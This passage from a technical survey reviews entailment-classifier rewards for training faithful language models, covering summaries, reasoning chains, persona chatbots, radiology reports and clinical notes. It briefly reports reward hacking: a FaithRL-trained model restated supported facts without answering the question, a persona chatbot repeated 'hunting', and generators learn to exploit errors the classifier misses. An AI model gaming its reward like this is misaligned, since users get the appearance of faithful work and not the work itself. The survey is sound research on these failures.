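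Under simplifying assumptions, this gradient is provably less noisy than one from a single reward if four times the average of $(N^-)^2$ is smaller than the number of tokens, where $N^-$ is the number of unsupported tokens in an answer. If exactly 2.77% of the tokens in every answer were unsupported, this condition would guarantee a less noisy gradient only for answers of up to about 325 tokens, though longer answers may benefit too.

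The table shows results for Qwen3-8B on the financial questions and on RAGTruth, a collection of tasks with supplied documents. "Faithful" is the percentage of answers with no unsupported claims. "Informative" is the percentage that kept enough of the information in the untrained model's answer.

| Reward | RAGTruth, faithful | RAGTruth, informative | Finance, faithful | Finance, informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
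| None | 40.4 | – | 34.6 | – |
| One verdict per answer | 89.8 | 55.6 | 90.2 | 39.1 |
| Share of correct claims, per answer | 92.0 | 73.8 | 91.7 | 51.1 |
| Balanced token weights | 98.4 | 71.1 | 92.5 | 57.9 |
| Token penalties only | 86.0 | 64.0 | 78.2 | 36.1 |
| Penalties, and +1 for each supported token | 72.2 | 89.8 | 49.6 | 77.4 |

Most of the improvement came without assigning credit to individual tokens. A single reward per answer raised faithfulness on RAGTruth from 40.4% to 92.0%, and balanced token weights added another 6.4 points. On the financial questions, the balanced weights added only 0.8 points, along with a larger gain in information. Token penalties without balancing produced fewer faithful answers than either whole-answer reward, so locating errors is not enough by itself.

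The faithfulness figures seem to come from the same Qwen3.5 model that supplied the rewards. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, compared the answers in pairs. On each dataset, it rated answers from the model trained on the share of correct claims higher than those from the model trained with token weights in only 37.2% of cases. When the smaller Qwen3-4B was trained instead, the figure was 57.7% on the financial questions.

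People checked Qwen3.5's verdicts on 90 outputs and found that nearly one in five of the claims it rejected was supported. Such false alarms harm training. When Li, Guo and colleagues deliberately marked 20% of supported tokens as errors, faithfulness on the financial questions fell from 92.5% to 76.5%. It fell only to 87.5% when they left 20% of the unsupported tokens unmarked.

### Finding the wrong words but scoring the whole answer

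Yu and colleagues also locate errors but do not use the locations to assign credit. Their reward model is generative, meaning that it writes out the unsupported passages instead of computing an entailment probability. They trained it with reinforcement learning on answers in which people had marked such passages. If $\hat S$ is the set of passages it finds in an answer $y$, the reward for faithfulness is

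$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat S \text{ is empty} \\ -|\hat S|/|y| & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the bars measure length in characters. An answer also earns a reward for good writing, but only if $\hat S$ is empty. This total applies to every token alike, so the credit problem remains.

The formula is also close to all-or-nothing. One invented five-character name in a 1,000-character answer gives −0.005, and five such names give −0.025. Removing four of the five therefore gains 0.02, while removing the last gains just over 1 and makes the writing reward available.

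Training Qwen3-4B this way lowered the rate of unfaithful summaries from 7.34% to 1.08%, and the rate of unfaithful answers to questions from 3.29% to 1.02%. The model's score on a creative writing test rose from 16.95% to 27.54%. With the faithfulness reward alone, the rate for summaries was even lower (0.72%), but the writing score fell to 9.74%.

The reward model used in training also judged faithfulness in these tests, and each experiment was run only once. On human-labeled summaries, the model had detected only 60.8% of the unfaithful ones. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that using the same model for training and evaluation limits what can be concluded from the results. No people judged the trained models' outputs.

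### Checking each sentence of the reasoning

Reasoning models write many intermediate steps before they answer, and developers often train them by rewarding only correct answers. Li and Ng suspected that this encourages false statements in those steps. They examined 200 questions that DeepSeek-V3 had answered correctly but the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had not, and traced most of R1's errors to a wrong intermediate step.

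Their method, FSPO, gives each reasoning sentence $z_j$ a score of 1 if the evidence entails it, 0 if it is neutral and −1 if the evidence contradicts it. The reward for an output with $N$ such sentences is

$$R(y) = R_{\text{answer}}(y) + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} R_{\text{fact}}(z_j)$$

where $R_{\text{answer}}$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Suppose a chain leads to the correct answer and contains two entailed sentences, a neutral one and a contradicted one. Its reward is 1 + (1 + 1 + 0 − 1)/4, or 1.25. If the samples for this question average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the output's advantage is (1.25 − 0.75)/0.5, or +1.

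FSPO then adjusts the sign for each sentence. Tokens in the entailed sentences keep +1, and those in the contradicted sentence get −1. If the output had an advantage of −1 instead, tokens in entailed sentences would get +1 and those in contradicted sentences would keep −1.

Neutral sentences in FSPO always keep the advantage of the whole output. Li and Ng chose this rule because reasoning contains phrases such as "Wait" that make no claim. But an invented detail that the evidence does not mention is also neutral, so FSPO makes it more probable whenever the output's advantage is positive. A strict entailment loss would penalize that detail. FSPO also differs from such a loss in giving the evidence only to the verifier, while the model's prompt contains just the question. It therefore trains the model to recall facts correctly rather than to stay faithful to a supplied text.

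The tests match that aim. Li and Ng trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 questions with evidence and about 8,000 mathematics problems. They report that its score rose from 48.0% to 83.0% on HaluEval-QA, where the model chooses the correct one of two answers, and from 38.2% to 58.4% on TruthfulQA, where a fine-tuned GPT-3 judges whether answers are true. A model trained on the same data with answer rewards alone scored lower than the FSPO model on HaluEval-QA. Neither test measures whether a text follows from its source.

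Li, Guo and colleagues tested FSPO on tasks including RAGTruth, where it raised the share of Qwen3-8B's final answers that were faithful from 40.4% to 73.1%. Rewarding the share of correct claims in the answer itself raised it to 92.0%.

### What rewarding only correct answers does to the reasoning

Nie and colleagues studied small reasoning models that answer questions from a supplied passage. Before training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 gave faithful answers to 67.4% of questions about news articles, but only 6.0% of its reasoning chains were free of unfaithful sentences. If the answer is correct, a reward for correctness reinforces the whole chain, including any sentences that misread the passage.

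They found that training the model on correct answers alone makes unfaithful reasoning worse. During this training, its answers to the news questions became more faithful, but fewer of its chains were free of errors. The share of error-free chains is a limited measure, because it started near zero and would also fall if the chains grew longer. They do not report what share of the sentences was unfaithful after this training. In the two other models they tested, rewarding correct answers made even the final answers less faithful. The table gives averages over five datasets, as judged by Qwen3-32B.

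| Model | Faithful answers before training (%) | Reward for correct answers only (%) | FaithRL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled (1.5 billion parameters) | 66.2 | 77.3 | 79.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 81.3 | 80.0 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 90.1 | 81.8 | 91.5 |

FaithRL gives every token a reward of −1 if the answer is wrong. If the answer is correct, each reasoning sentence gets 1 when HHEM-2.1 classifies it as supported by the passage and −1 otherwise. The reward for the final answer's tokens depends only on correctness. FaithRL is not a strict entailment loss, because it penalizes supported sentences that lead to a wrong answer and never checks the final answer against the passage.

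The sentence rewards led to a new kind of reward hacking. Asked whether the director of *Wild City* or of *Codine* was born earlier, one model repeatedly restated who had directed each film without comparing the birth dates. The passage supported nearly every sentence, but the response did not answer the question. FaithRL therefore subtracts a penalty from the reward for supported sentences that closely repeat earlier ones.

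The program also resamples when HHEM-2.1 rejects a sentence. It keeps the chain up to that point and has the model write a new continuation. If the original version gets a reward of −1 and the new one gets 1, the shared beginning gets an average reward of 0 and the two continuations get opposite rewards. The comparison isolates the effect of the rejected sentence and what follows it, much as near-identical preference pairs do.

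This comparison seems to matter more than the sentence rewards. Without resampling, the distilled model's average faithfulness was 67.2%, barely above the untrained model and 10 points below the model trained only on correct answers. Nie and colleagues do not say whether this run used as many samples per question as the others.

With the full method, the share of unfaithful sentences in reasoning chains that led to correct answers fell from 21.0% to 7.5% for the distilled model and from 8.3% to 5.4% for Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-32B, which had not supplied the rewards, classified the sentences. People checked only the verifier, HHEM-2.1, on 200 outputs. It found 83.3% of the errors they had marked, and 86.1% of its flags were correct.

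### Support for a step and support for the final text

Good reasoning may include statements that the source doesn't support, whereas a summary should not. For example, a model might generate the guess that Ringo Lam was born before Henri Colpi, then discard it after checking the dates. An entailment classifier that scores each sentence separately could penalize the discarded guess, even though it would not mislead anyone reading the answer.

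Researchers also call reasoning "faithful" in a different sense, when its steps match the computation that produced the answer, as in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). A sentence can follow from the passage and still play no part in that computation. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (2026) therefore separately tests two properties that HHEM-2.1 does not measure: whether the reasoning affects the model's answer, and whether it is explicit enough to lead a verifier to the same answer.

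A correct chain of reasoning can still end in a wrong answer. This was the second most common kind of error among the 200 that Li and Ng examined. A system meant to produce faithful text therefore still has to check the text itself.

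## Entailment rewards in dialogue and radiology reports

Researchers have adapted entailment rewards to chatbots that play a character and to systems that write chest X-ray reports, but the adapted rewards measure something weaker than whether the source supports the output. The chatbot has only a few sentences about its character to stay faithful to, and much of an ordinary conversation is about other things. The X-ray system works from images and has no source text.

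### How Dialogue NLI labels a reply

*Dialogue Natural Language Inference* (Welleck, Weston and colleagues, 2018) introduced the dataset that Li, Roller and colleagues later used for unlikelihood training. Its sentences come from Persona-Chat, a collection of conversations in which each speaker has an assigned persona, a character described in four or five short sentences such as "i have a pet dog".

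Annotators first reduced each of the 10,832 persona sentences to a triple, such as (i, have_pet, dog). A program then gave the same triple to a reply if the speaker's persona contained it and the reply mentioned a dog or closely resembled the persona sentence. The labels follow from the triples:

- *Entailment:* Both sentences have the same triple. A reply about "my chess tournaments" goes with "i like to play chess".
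- *Contradiction:* The triples conflict, as with liking and disliking cooking, being short and being tall, or having three sisters and having four.
- *Neutral:* The reply has no triple ("how are you today?"), or the triples concern separate facts, such as a car and a pet.

Contradiction is defined broadly, as two statements that the same person is unlikely to make. "I'm a lawyer" and "i'm a doctor" therefore count as a contradiction, although a few people are both.

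The Dialogue NLI training set has 310,110 pairs. Three crowdworkers checked each of the 16,500 test pairs, and a majority confirmed the automatic label for only 75% of them, so the training labels probably contain many mistakes too. The dataset was still needed, because a classifier trained on photo captions was right on 46% of the full test set, while the best one trained on Dialogue NLI was right on 88%.

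The entailment label is weaker evidence of faithfulness in persona-based dialogue than in summarization. When a pair contains a reply and a persona sentence, the reply is usually the premise, whereas faithfulness requires the persona to entail the reply. "I am 40 and i own a yacht" entails "i'm 40 years old", but nothing in the persona supports the yacht. A reply that states one persona fact can therefore get the label, whatever else it adds.

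### Two rewards for staying in character

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Persona Consistent Dialogues by Exploiting Natural Language Inference*, trained a classifier on Dialogue NLI and used it to reward a recurrent chatbot. For each persona sentence $i$, the classifier gives a probability $e_i$ of entailment and $c_i$ of contradiction. The reward uses only the highest of each:

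$$r_{\max} = \max_i e_i - \max_j c_j$$

A second classifier estimates the probability $r_{\text{nat}}$ that a person wrote the reply, and the total reward is $0.4\,r_{\text{nat}} + 0.6\,r_{\max}$. To assign credit to individual words, the program completes each unfinished reply five times and averages the rewards.

Mesgar, Simpson and Gurevych (2020), in *Improving Factual Consistency Between a Response and Persona Facts*, average over all $n$ persona sentences and make contradictions count double:

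$$r_{\text{avg}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (e_i - 2c_i)$$

This makes up 40% of their total reward. The rest comes from similarity to the previous message (16%), fluency according to a language model (22%) and the absence of repeated words (22%).

Suppose a persona has five sentences, two of which say that the speaker is 40 and works as a car salesman. In the table, the classifier gives 0.95 to every entailment or contradiction that is present and 0 to everything else.

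| Reply | $r_{\max}$ | $r_{\text{avg}}$ |
|---|---|---|
| i own a yacht | 0 | 0 |
| i am 40 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| i am 40 and i sell cars | 0.95 | 0.38 |
| i am 50 | −0.95 | −0.38 |
| i am 50 and i sell cars | 0 | −0.19 |

With the maximum, one correct fact cancels out a contradiction. The average still penalizes a reply that contains both, but it also rewards every additional persona fact, which encourages the chatbot to recite its persona. When Mesgar and colleagues trained on $r_{\text{avg}}$ alone, a chatbot whose persona included "i like hunting" answered every message with the word "hunting" repeated several times.

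### Avoiding contradiction is easier than being entailed

Neither reward penalizes a reply for mentioning something absent from the persona, such as a yacht, and this is reasonable in conversation. Song and colleagues ran a classifier on the human-written replies in Persona-Chat, which labelled 48.0% as entailing a persona sentence, 1.2% as contradicting one and the rest as neutral. People greet each other, ask questions and mention things that are not in their persona. Song and colleagues therefore define a consistent reply as one that contradicts no persona sentence, although their reward also favours entailment.

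A chatbot can meet this definition by avoiding its persona. Mesgar and colleagues trained one version on fluency alone and compared each of its replies with each persona sentence. Only 0.2% of these pairs were contradictions, the lowest share of any version they compared in detail, and 0.5% were entailments, so nearly all were neutral. A low contradiction rate would be much weaker evidence of faithfulness in a summary, where neutral statements count as errors.

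### Consistency according to classifiers and people

Song and colleagues measured consistency with a classifier that had not supplied the reward. In the table, lower perplexity indicates more fluent text.

| Training | Entailed (%) | Contradicting (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.2 | 12.1 | 34.5 |
| With naturalness reward | 14.0 | 11.3 | 32.3 |
| With entailment reward | 17.1 | 7.2 | 41.3 |
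| With both rewards | 19.1 | 5.6 | 29.9 |

The entailment reward accounted for most of the drop in contradictions, but used alone it made the replies less fluent. A more accurate reward classifier made little difference. When the classifier was right on 81% of test pairs instead of 89%, training with both rewards gave a contradiction rate of 5.9%.

The evaluation classifier was also trained on Dialogue NLI, so it may share mistakes with the reward classifier. The scoring rule would also miss some errors, such as "I am 50 and i sell cars", because it counts a reply as entailed if the reply entails any persona sentence, even if it contradicts another.

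Song and colleagues also asked people to judge consistency but found no significant differences, because the judges labeled most replies neutral. In a separate quality rating, the chatbot received the lowest grade 18.0% of the time, compared with 22.4% for a similar model without rewards. That grade covers replies that contradict the persona, but also irrelevant and ungrammatical ones.

Mesgar and colleagues got clearer ratings. They started with a chatbot based on GPT, an early pretrained language model, and had seven people judge 100 replies from each version.

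| Judgment | Cross-entropy (%) | With rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 43.7 | 52.7 |
| Neutral | 38.6 | 33.3 |
| Contradicting | 17.7 | 14.0 |

If all 700 ratings per version were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4 to 14 points for the increase in consistent replies and about 0 to 7.5 points for the drop in contradictions. The drop is therefore uncertain even on this generous assumption. In the paper's breakdown, training removed about 90 of the 124 "contradicting" ratings but introduced about 65 new ones where the earlier reply had been consistent or neutral.

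The label "consistent" was also lenient. Judges were to use it for any reply that was relevant to a persona fact and contradicted neither the persona nor the conversation. A reply that mentions the speaker's dogs and makes up a prize that one of them won would count as consistent.

Contradictions barely fell by the reward classifier's measure, from 1.82% to 1.75%. These percentages count pairs of one reply and one persona sentence. A persona has at most five sentences, so 1.82% of pairs could correspond to as many as 9% of replies. The judges found contradictions in 17.7% of replies. Their figure is higher partly because they also considered the earlier conversation. The entailment reward ignores that conversation, so it doesn't penalize a chatbot for claiming to own a yacht and later denying it.

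Welleck and colleagues had used their classifier to move contradictory replies down a list of candidates, without further training the chatbot. The share of replies that human annotators marked as contradictory fell from 25% to 16%, adjusted for how lenient each annotator was. The chatbots differ too much for direct comparison, but rewards have not clearly done better than this simpler method. BoB, one of the later systems that *MoCoRP* (2025) describes, used unlikelihood training instead of a reward.

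### Teaching a classifier to compare radiology reports

In radiology, the evidence is an image, which a text classifier cannot process. Miura, Zhang and colleagues therefore compared each generated report with the one a radiologist had written for the same X-rays (*Improving Factual Completeness and Consistency of Image-to-Text Radiology Report Generation*, 2020). The reward is reference-based, like those for video captions, but each examination has only one reference.

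An existing classifier for medical text correctly labeled only 53.3% of sentence pairs from radiology reports. Miura and colleagues created 6,000 more training pairs by applying six rules to sentences from real reports. For an entailment pair, the sentences must be similar, and every medical term in the hypothesis must also appear in the premise. For a contradiction, the terms must overlap and one sentence must be negated, as in "small bilateral pleural effusions" (small amounts of fluid around both lungs) and "No pleural effusions". The other four rules produce neutral pairs. Accuracy rose to 77.8% on 480 pairs that a medical expert and a language expert had labeled.

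The rules are rough. One example entailment pairs a "mildly enlarged" heart with a "mild-to-moderately enlarged" one, so the classifier learns to overlook some differences in severity. A change of side, such as from "left" to "right", makes a pair neutral. This is logically correct, because a patient can have fluid on both sides, but it causes a problem in the reward.

### Combining entailment with medical terms

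The simpler of their two rewards counts matching terms for diseases and body parts. It gives full credit to "moderate left pleural effusion" when the reference is "no left pleural effusion", because both contain "pleural" and "effusion". The second reward adds the classifier. For a term $t$ in sentence $h$ of one report, the program finds the most similar sentence $p$ in the other report and computes

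$$\phi(t) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } p \text{ entails } h \\ 1 & \text{if } t \text{ is in the other report and } p \text{ does not contradict } h \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Precision is the average of $\phi$ over the generated report's terms, and recall is the average over the reference's terms. The reward is their harmonic mean, so leaving out findings lowers it.

In the example, the classifier should find a contradiction, and both terms lose their credit. But if the reference has a small effusion on the right and the generated report puts it on the left, the rules make the pair neutral. Both terms match, so the report keeps full credit despite the error.

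Miura and colleagues weighted this reward and BERTScore at 0.495 each and cross-entropy at 0.01. They trained with the self-critical method.

### Clinical accuracy and the radiologists' verdict

To measure clinical accuracy, the program CheXbert extracted five conditions from the generated and reference reports for 2,347 examinations. The reference reports contained 2,713 positive findings. The last two columns are estimated from the published precision and recall.

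| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Correct findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2Gen, an earlier system | 41.2 | 29.8 | 34.6 | 810 | 1,150 |
| New model, cross-entropy | 48.9 | 41.1 | 44.7 | 1,120 | 1,170 |
| With BERTScore reward | 46.3 | 67.5 | 54.9 | 1,830 | 2,120 |
| With BERTScore and terms | 46.3 | 73.2 | 56.7 | 1,990 | 2,300 |
| With BERTScore, terms and entailment | 50.3 | 65.1 | 56.7 | 1,770 | 1,750 |

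The best F1 is 22.1 points above R2Gen's, but 20.3 of those points come from the new model and the BERTScore reward. Matching terms adds the other 1.8, and entailment adds nothing.

Compared with matching terms alone, adding entailment removed about 550 false findings but made the model miss about 220 more real ones. Miura and colleagues had added the classifier to stop the model from reporting too much disease. The model did report less, though about half of its positive findings were still false. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends on the relative harm of a false alarm and a missed condition, which F1 doesn't take into account.

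CheXbert's scores also leave out much of what a report contains. In one example, mild edema (fluid in the lungs) "cannot be excluded" according to the reference, but the entailment-trained model wrote, "There is mild pulmonary edema."

Two radiologists compared reports from R2Gen and a new model, trained only with BERTScore and cross-entropy, against the references for 100 examinations. They judged the new model's report closer to the reference in 36.5% of cases and R2Gen's in 12.0%, with no difference in the rest. Miura and colleagues chose this model because it was their simplest, and hoped the result would extend to the others. The radiologists did not judge any reports from the entailment-trained model, so their ratings provide no evidence about entailment.

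### Later rewards for clinical text

Later radiology systems have often used other rewards. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) rewards agreement with the reference on medical terms and the relations between them, taken from a graph called RadGraph. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) combines RadGraph with CheXbert labels. These rewards can fail too. In *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a RadGraph reward improved only the RadGraph score and led to very short reports.

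The "Impression" that concludes a radiology report has a text as its source, because it should follow from the "Findings". In *RadHiera*, Du, Yang and Li (2025) reward agreement between the two sections by comparing disease labels instead of using an entailment classifier.

Researchers have continued to use entailment rewards for writing clinical notes from doctor-patient conversations, a task where the source is text. In *Optimizing Long-Form Clinical Text Generation with Claim-Based Rewards*, Jhaveri, Kim and colleagues (2025) check entailment in both directions. Precision is the share of the note's claims that the conversation entails, and recall is the share of the conversation's claims that the note entails. The reward is the harmonic mean of the two, so a vague note with few claims scores poorly.

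Training Llama-3.1-8B this way raised precision from 84.4% to 89.9% and recall from 64.6% to 69.2%, as measured by the same method that supplied the reward. When GPT-5 compared notes from a second dataset, it counted fewer unsupported statements after training, but chose the old and new notes as more factual about equally often. No clinicians judged the notes.

In *ASCRIBE*, Kalavantavanich, Ponarchar and colleagues (2026) applied similar rewards to Thai consultations and also rewarded the model for picking out the important facts before writing. For a small Gemma model, the share of important and minor facts that the note covered rose from 44.2% to 62.1%. The share of the note's statements that the conversation supported hardly changed, from 87.0% to 87.1%, so the gain was almost entirely in completeness. With a plain ROUGE reward, support was 86.8%, but the notes covered far fewer facts.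 Kalavantavanich and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluation metrics also serve as rewards and that physicians have yet to evaluate the notes in use.

### Errors that clinicians counted

A search of arXiv and PubMed in late 2026 found no study that trained a model on an entailment reward and had clinicians count the errors in its output. *Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) comes close, but its physicians compared pairs of reports on correctness and four other criteria and chose the better report instead of counting errors. Radiologists did count errors for ReXVal and RadEvalExpert, two datasets described in *RadMatch* (2026), but researchers use these datasets to test automatic metrics.

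The nearest evidence comes from preference training. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Kuthpadi Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) had models turn hospital records into discharge instructions for patients. A program called MedCAT linked medical terms in the record and the summary to standard concepts and flagged concepts in the summary that the record didn't support. The model then revised its summary, and the two versions formed a preference pair for DPO. MedCAT matches concepts and does not judge entailment.

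Clinicians marked the errors in each summary without knowing which model had written it. Two clinicians annotated each summary from Llama-3.1-8B and then resolved their disagreements.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Unsupported | Contradicting or incorrect | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21 | 8 | 29 |
| Fine-tuned on clinicians' references | 50 | 7 | 57 |
| After preference training | 7 | 8 | 15 |

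Preference training halved the errors, while fine-tuning on references nearly doubled them, which is roughly what one would expect from references that go beyond their source. The clinicians' average rating for relevance rose from 3.23 to 3.90 out of 5, so the model did not simply leave out useful content. However, the sample was small. The published averages are consistent with 40 ratings per model, or about 20 summaries with two ratings each. If the two models made errors at the same rate and each error were independent, a split as uneven as 29 to 15 would occur about 5% of the time.

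All of the improvement was in unsupported statements, not contradictions. When Llama revised its summaries with MedCAT's help but without any training, the clinicians found only one contradiction, so MedCAT may not be the reason, even though matching concepts is a poor way to notice that a summary reverses what the record says. A single clinician counted the errors for two smaller models, and preference training reduced the total from 26 to 13 for one and from 15 to 13 for the other.

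## Errors that entailment classifiers miss, and how training can exploit them

The evidence for entailment training depends on a classifier's scores when nobody has checked the generator's output by hand. In 2019 Falke and colleagues tested five entailment classifiers on news summaries, and only one clearly helped to identify the correct summaries. Newer classifiers are much more accurate. But a generator trained on a classifier's scores will write more of what the classifier wrongly accepts, so an error rate that is small in a test can grow during training.

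### Choosing summaries by entailment score

Falke and colleagues first counted errors in summaries of 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Nine crowdworkers checked each summary sentence against the article, and a summary counted as incorrect if any of its sentences was incorrect. Information that did not appear in the article counted as an error even if nothing there contradicted it. In a trial on 50 summaries, the combined verdicts of nine workers agreed well with those of two annotators from the laboratory.

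| System | Incorrect summaries (%) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Pointer-generator | 8 | 39.5 |
| Sentence selection followed by rewriting | 26 | 40.9 |
| Bottom-up summarization | 25 | 41.5 |

The two newer systems rephrase more than the pointer-generator and made about three times as many errors, yet they scored higher on ROUGE. Many of the errors recombined words from the article. For example, one article reported that the duchess was about to have a baby, which would make Prince George an older brother, and the pointer-generator wrote that "prince george is due to give birth to her second child".

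To test whether entailment could prevent such errors, the team had crowdworkers label five candidate summaries from the sentence-rewriting system as correct or incorrect for each of 200 validation articles. For 107 articles, the five included both correct and incorrect summaries, so the choice between them mattered. A classifier then compared every summary sentence with every article sentence. Each summary sentence was scored by its highest entailment probability, and each candidate by the average score of its sentences. The highest-scoring candidate replaced the system's first choice.

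| Classifier | Trained on | Incorrect first choices (%) | Errors fixed | Errors introduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (system's own ranking) | – | 42.1 | – | – |
| Decomposable attention | SNLI | 51.4 | 13 | 23 |
| Shortcut-stacked encoder | MultiNLI | 45.8 | 18 | 22 |
| ESIM | SNLI | 39.3 | 23 | 20 |
| InferSent | MultiNLI | 38.3 | 24 | 20 |
| BERT | MultiNLI | 28.0 | 25 | 10 |

A random choice would have been wrong 50.7% of the time, so the first classifier was no better than chance. BERT did help, since a split as uneven as 25 to 10 would occur only about 2% of the time if it had no effect. But the table covers only the 107 articles where reranking can change the outcome. Over all 200 articles, the net gain of 15 correct summaries is 7.5 percentage points, about half the gain in the table.

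The team then reranked summaries of 100 test articles and had people check the results. They did not yet have the BERT classifier, so they used ESIM, and the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. ESIM fixed 11 summaries and spoiled 14. Chance easily explains that difference, so the test shows no benefit but doesn't establish any harm. ESIM also chose among 100 candidates per article this time instead of five, so there were more chances for an incorrect summary to score highly.

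In a simpler test, each classifier compared a correct and an incorrect summary sentence with the same source sentence. ESIM chose the incorrect sentence in 32.4% of 373 pairs, BERT in 35.9%, and crowdworkers in 16.1%. Goyal and Durrett later tested their arc classifier on the same pairs, and it was wrong in 16.4%, so a classifier roughly matched crowdworkers on this task within about a year.

### Word overlap, short premises and unfamiliar text

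One of Falke and colleagues' examples concerns a house that was built for Malcolm Fraser, a former Australian prime minister, and his wife, and opened for inspection a day after his death. An incorrect candidate summary read, "the home was built for inspection, just a day after his sudden passing". All five classifiers gave this sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%. Only BERT gave a correct alternative a higher probability (99%, versus 96% for the incorrect summary).

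Every word of the false sentence comes from the source, in nearly the same order. Classifiers often learn from their training data that a hypothesis made of the premise's words usually follows from it. This shortcut makes them miss intrinsic errors, which misrepresent material from the source.

Falke and colleagues also blame the change of domain, from photo captions and the mixed genres of MultiNLI to news. ESIM and the decomposable attention model had similar accuracy on SNLI's test pairs (88.5% and 86.4%), but one slightly improved the choice of summaries and the other made it worse. Accuracy on entailment benchmarks therefore did not reliably predict how well a classifier would do on summaries.

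Premise length also matters. *Falsesum* (Utama, Bambrick and colleagues, 2022) reports that the average premise in FactCC, a collection of news articles with summaries, has 546 words, about 25 times as many as in MultiNLI. A classifier trained on MultiNLI and set up to read long inputs averaged 51.4% on four tests with summaries, where always giving the same answer would score about 50%. Adding training data with longer premises raised the average only slightly, to 53.2% with ANLI and 55.4% with another dataset of long documents.

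Training on realistic errors helped much more. Utama and colleagues removed phrases from human-written summaries and trained a model to fill the gaps with plausible but wrong material, either taken from elsewhere in the article or invented. After training on these examples, the classifier averaged 74.2%. A manual check found that 14% to 19% of the summaries labeled false were not false.

In *SummaC*, Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021) applied ordinary entailment classifiers to pairs of single sentences instead of whole documents. In one of their examples, a classifier given a whole article and a three-sentence summary put the probability of entailment at 0.91, although nothing in the article supported the third sentence. When the same classifier compared each summary sentence with individual article sentences, the highest probabilities for the three summary sentences were 0.98, 0.99 and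 0.04, which exposed the error. Across six datasets, this approach with a small trained layer on top (SummaC-Conv) reached a balanced accuracy of 74.4%, compared with 61.3% for a classifier applied to whole documents. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faithful summaries accepted and the share of unfaithful ones rejected, so guessing scores 50%.

The training data account for much of this difference. A classifier trained on MultiNLI and a set of Wikipedia revisions scored 72.1% when reading whole documents. Training on SNLI alone gave at most 66.6%, even with sentence-by-sentence comparison. The classifiers used for the 2017 and 2018 rewards were trained partly or entirely on SNLI captions.

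Comparing single sentences also causes classifiers to miss some errors. *MiniCheck* (2024) gives the example of a summary in which airlines call weather and labor problems beyond their control "but experts disagree". In the interview it summarizes, the expert accepts the excuse about weather and rejects only the one about labor. A classifier can detect this error only by splitting the claim into its parts and reading several sentences together.

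### Accuracy since 2019

*TRUE* (2022) compares 12 metrics on 11 collections of texts that people had labeled as faithful or not. Its measure, AUC, is the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen faithful text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unfaithful one, so guessing gives 50. An 11-billion-parameter T5 trained on ANLI averaged 81.5 across the collections and scored 77.9 on the XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had collected. Roit and colleagues used the same kind of classifier as a reward. Averaging the T5's scores with those of two other metrics raised the average AUC to 86.0.

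Some of the classifiers' apparent mistakes are annotation errors. *TRUE* reports that the human label was incorrect for 35 of 80 texts on which the three best metrics all disagreed with it, compared with 10 of 100 randomly sampled texts. The metrics' real mistakes include missing small errors in otherwise accurate texts, such as a summary that called "philately" a French word when the source called it the English version of one. Metrics that average over parts of a text can miss these errors because the correct parts outweigh the wrong one. *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) addresses this by flagging the whole response if even one claim is confidently contradicted.

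A good AUC can also exaggerate how useful a classifier is for training. AUC mostly compares texts about different sources, but a policy gradient or a preference pair compares outputs for the same source, which may differ by a single name. Rewards that count verdicts, like the one in AgreeSum, also need a cut-off between acceptance and rejection, and a good AUC doesn't guarantee a good cut-off. *Schroedinger's Threshold* (2024) examines this problem on data from the same benchmark.

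*MiniCheck* later described a checker with 770 million parameters that matched GPT-4's accuracy on ten human-labeled datasets at a 400th of the cost, and beat earlier specialized systems by 4 to 10 points. GPT-4 wrote synthetic training data for the checker. For each fact in a claim, it wrote two sentences that support the fact only in combination, and then a document containing both. A document that leaves out one of the two sentences no longer supports the claim, so the classifier has to learn to combine evidence.

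Detection was still error-prone in 2026. *Just Ask Jev* (2026) tests a detector that was not trained on the benchmarks and reports a median AUC of 82.3 over six collections, with 75.5 on one part of the collection introduced with MiniCheck. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) reports that current language models can detect unsupported statements to some extent but are still weak at locating and correcting them, an ability that rewards for single words and claims rely on.

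Tests on artificial errors overstate how well detectors work. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) report that a trained detector reached an F1 score of 99.6% on answers that a model had been told to write with false statements, but only 66% to 69% on answers with naturally occurring errors. Goyal and Durrett had found the same weakness on XSum summaries five years earlier.

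### A check on clinical trial summaries

A classifier poorly matched to its task can leave almost nothing to train on. In *Faithful by Design*, Williams (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash summarize the records of 200 clinical trials for doctors, patients and insurers. A small entailment classifier compared each sentence of the 1,800 summaries with the trial record. One annotator then rated 51 of them on six aspects of faithfulness, from 1 (a clear violation) to 3 (fully faithful).

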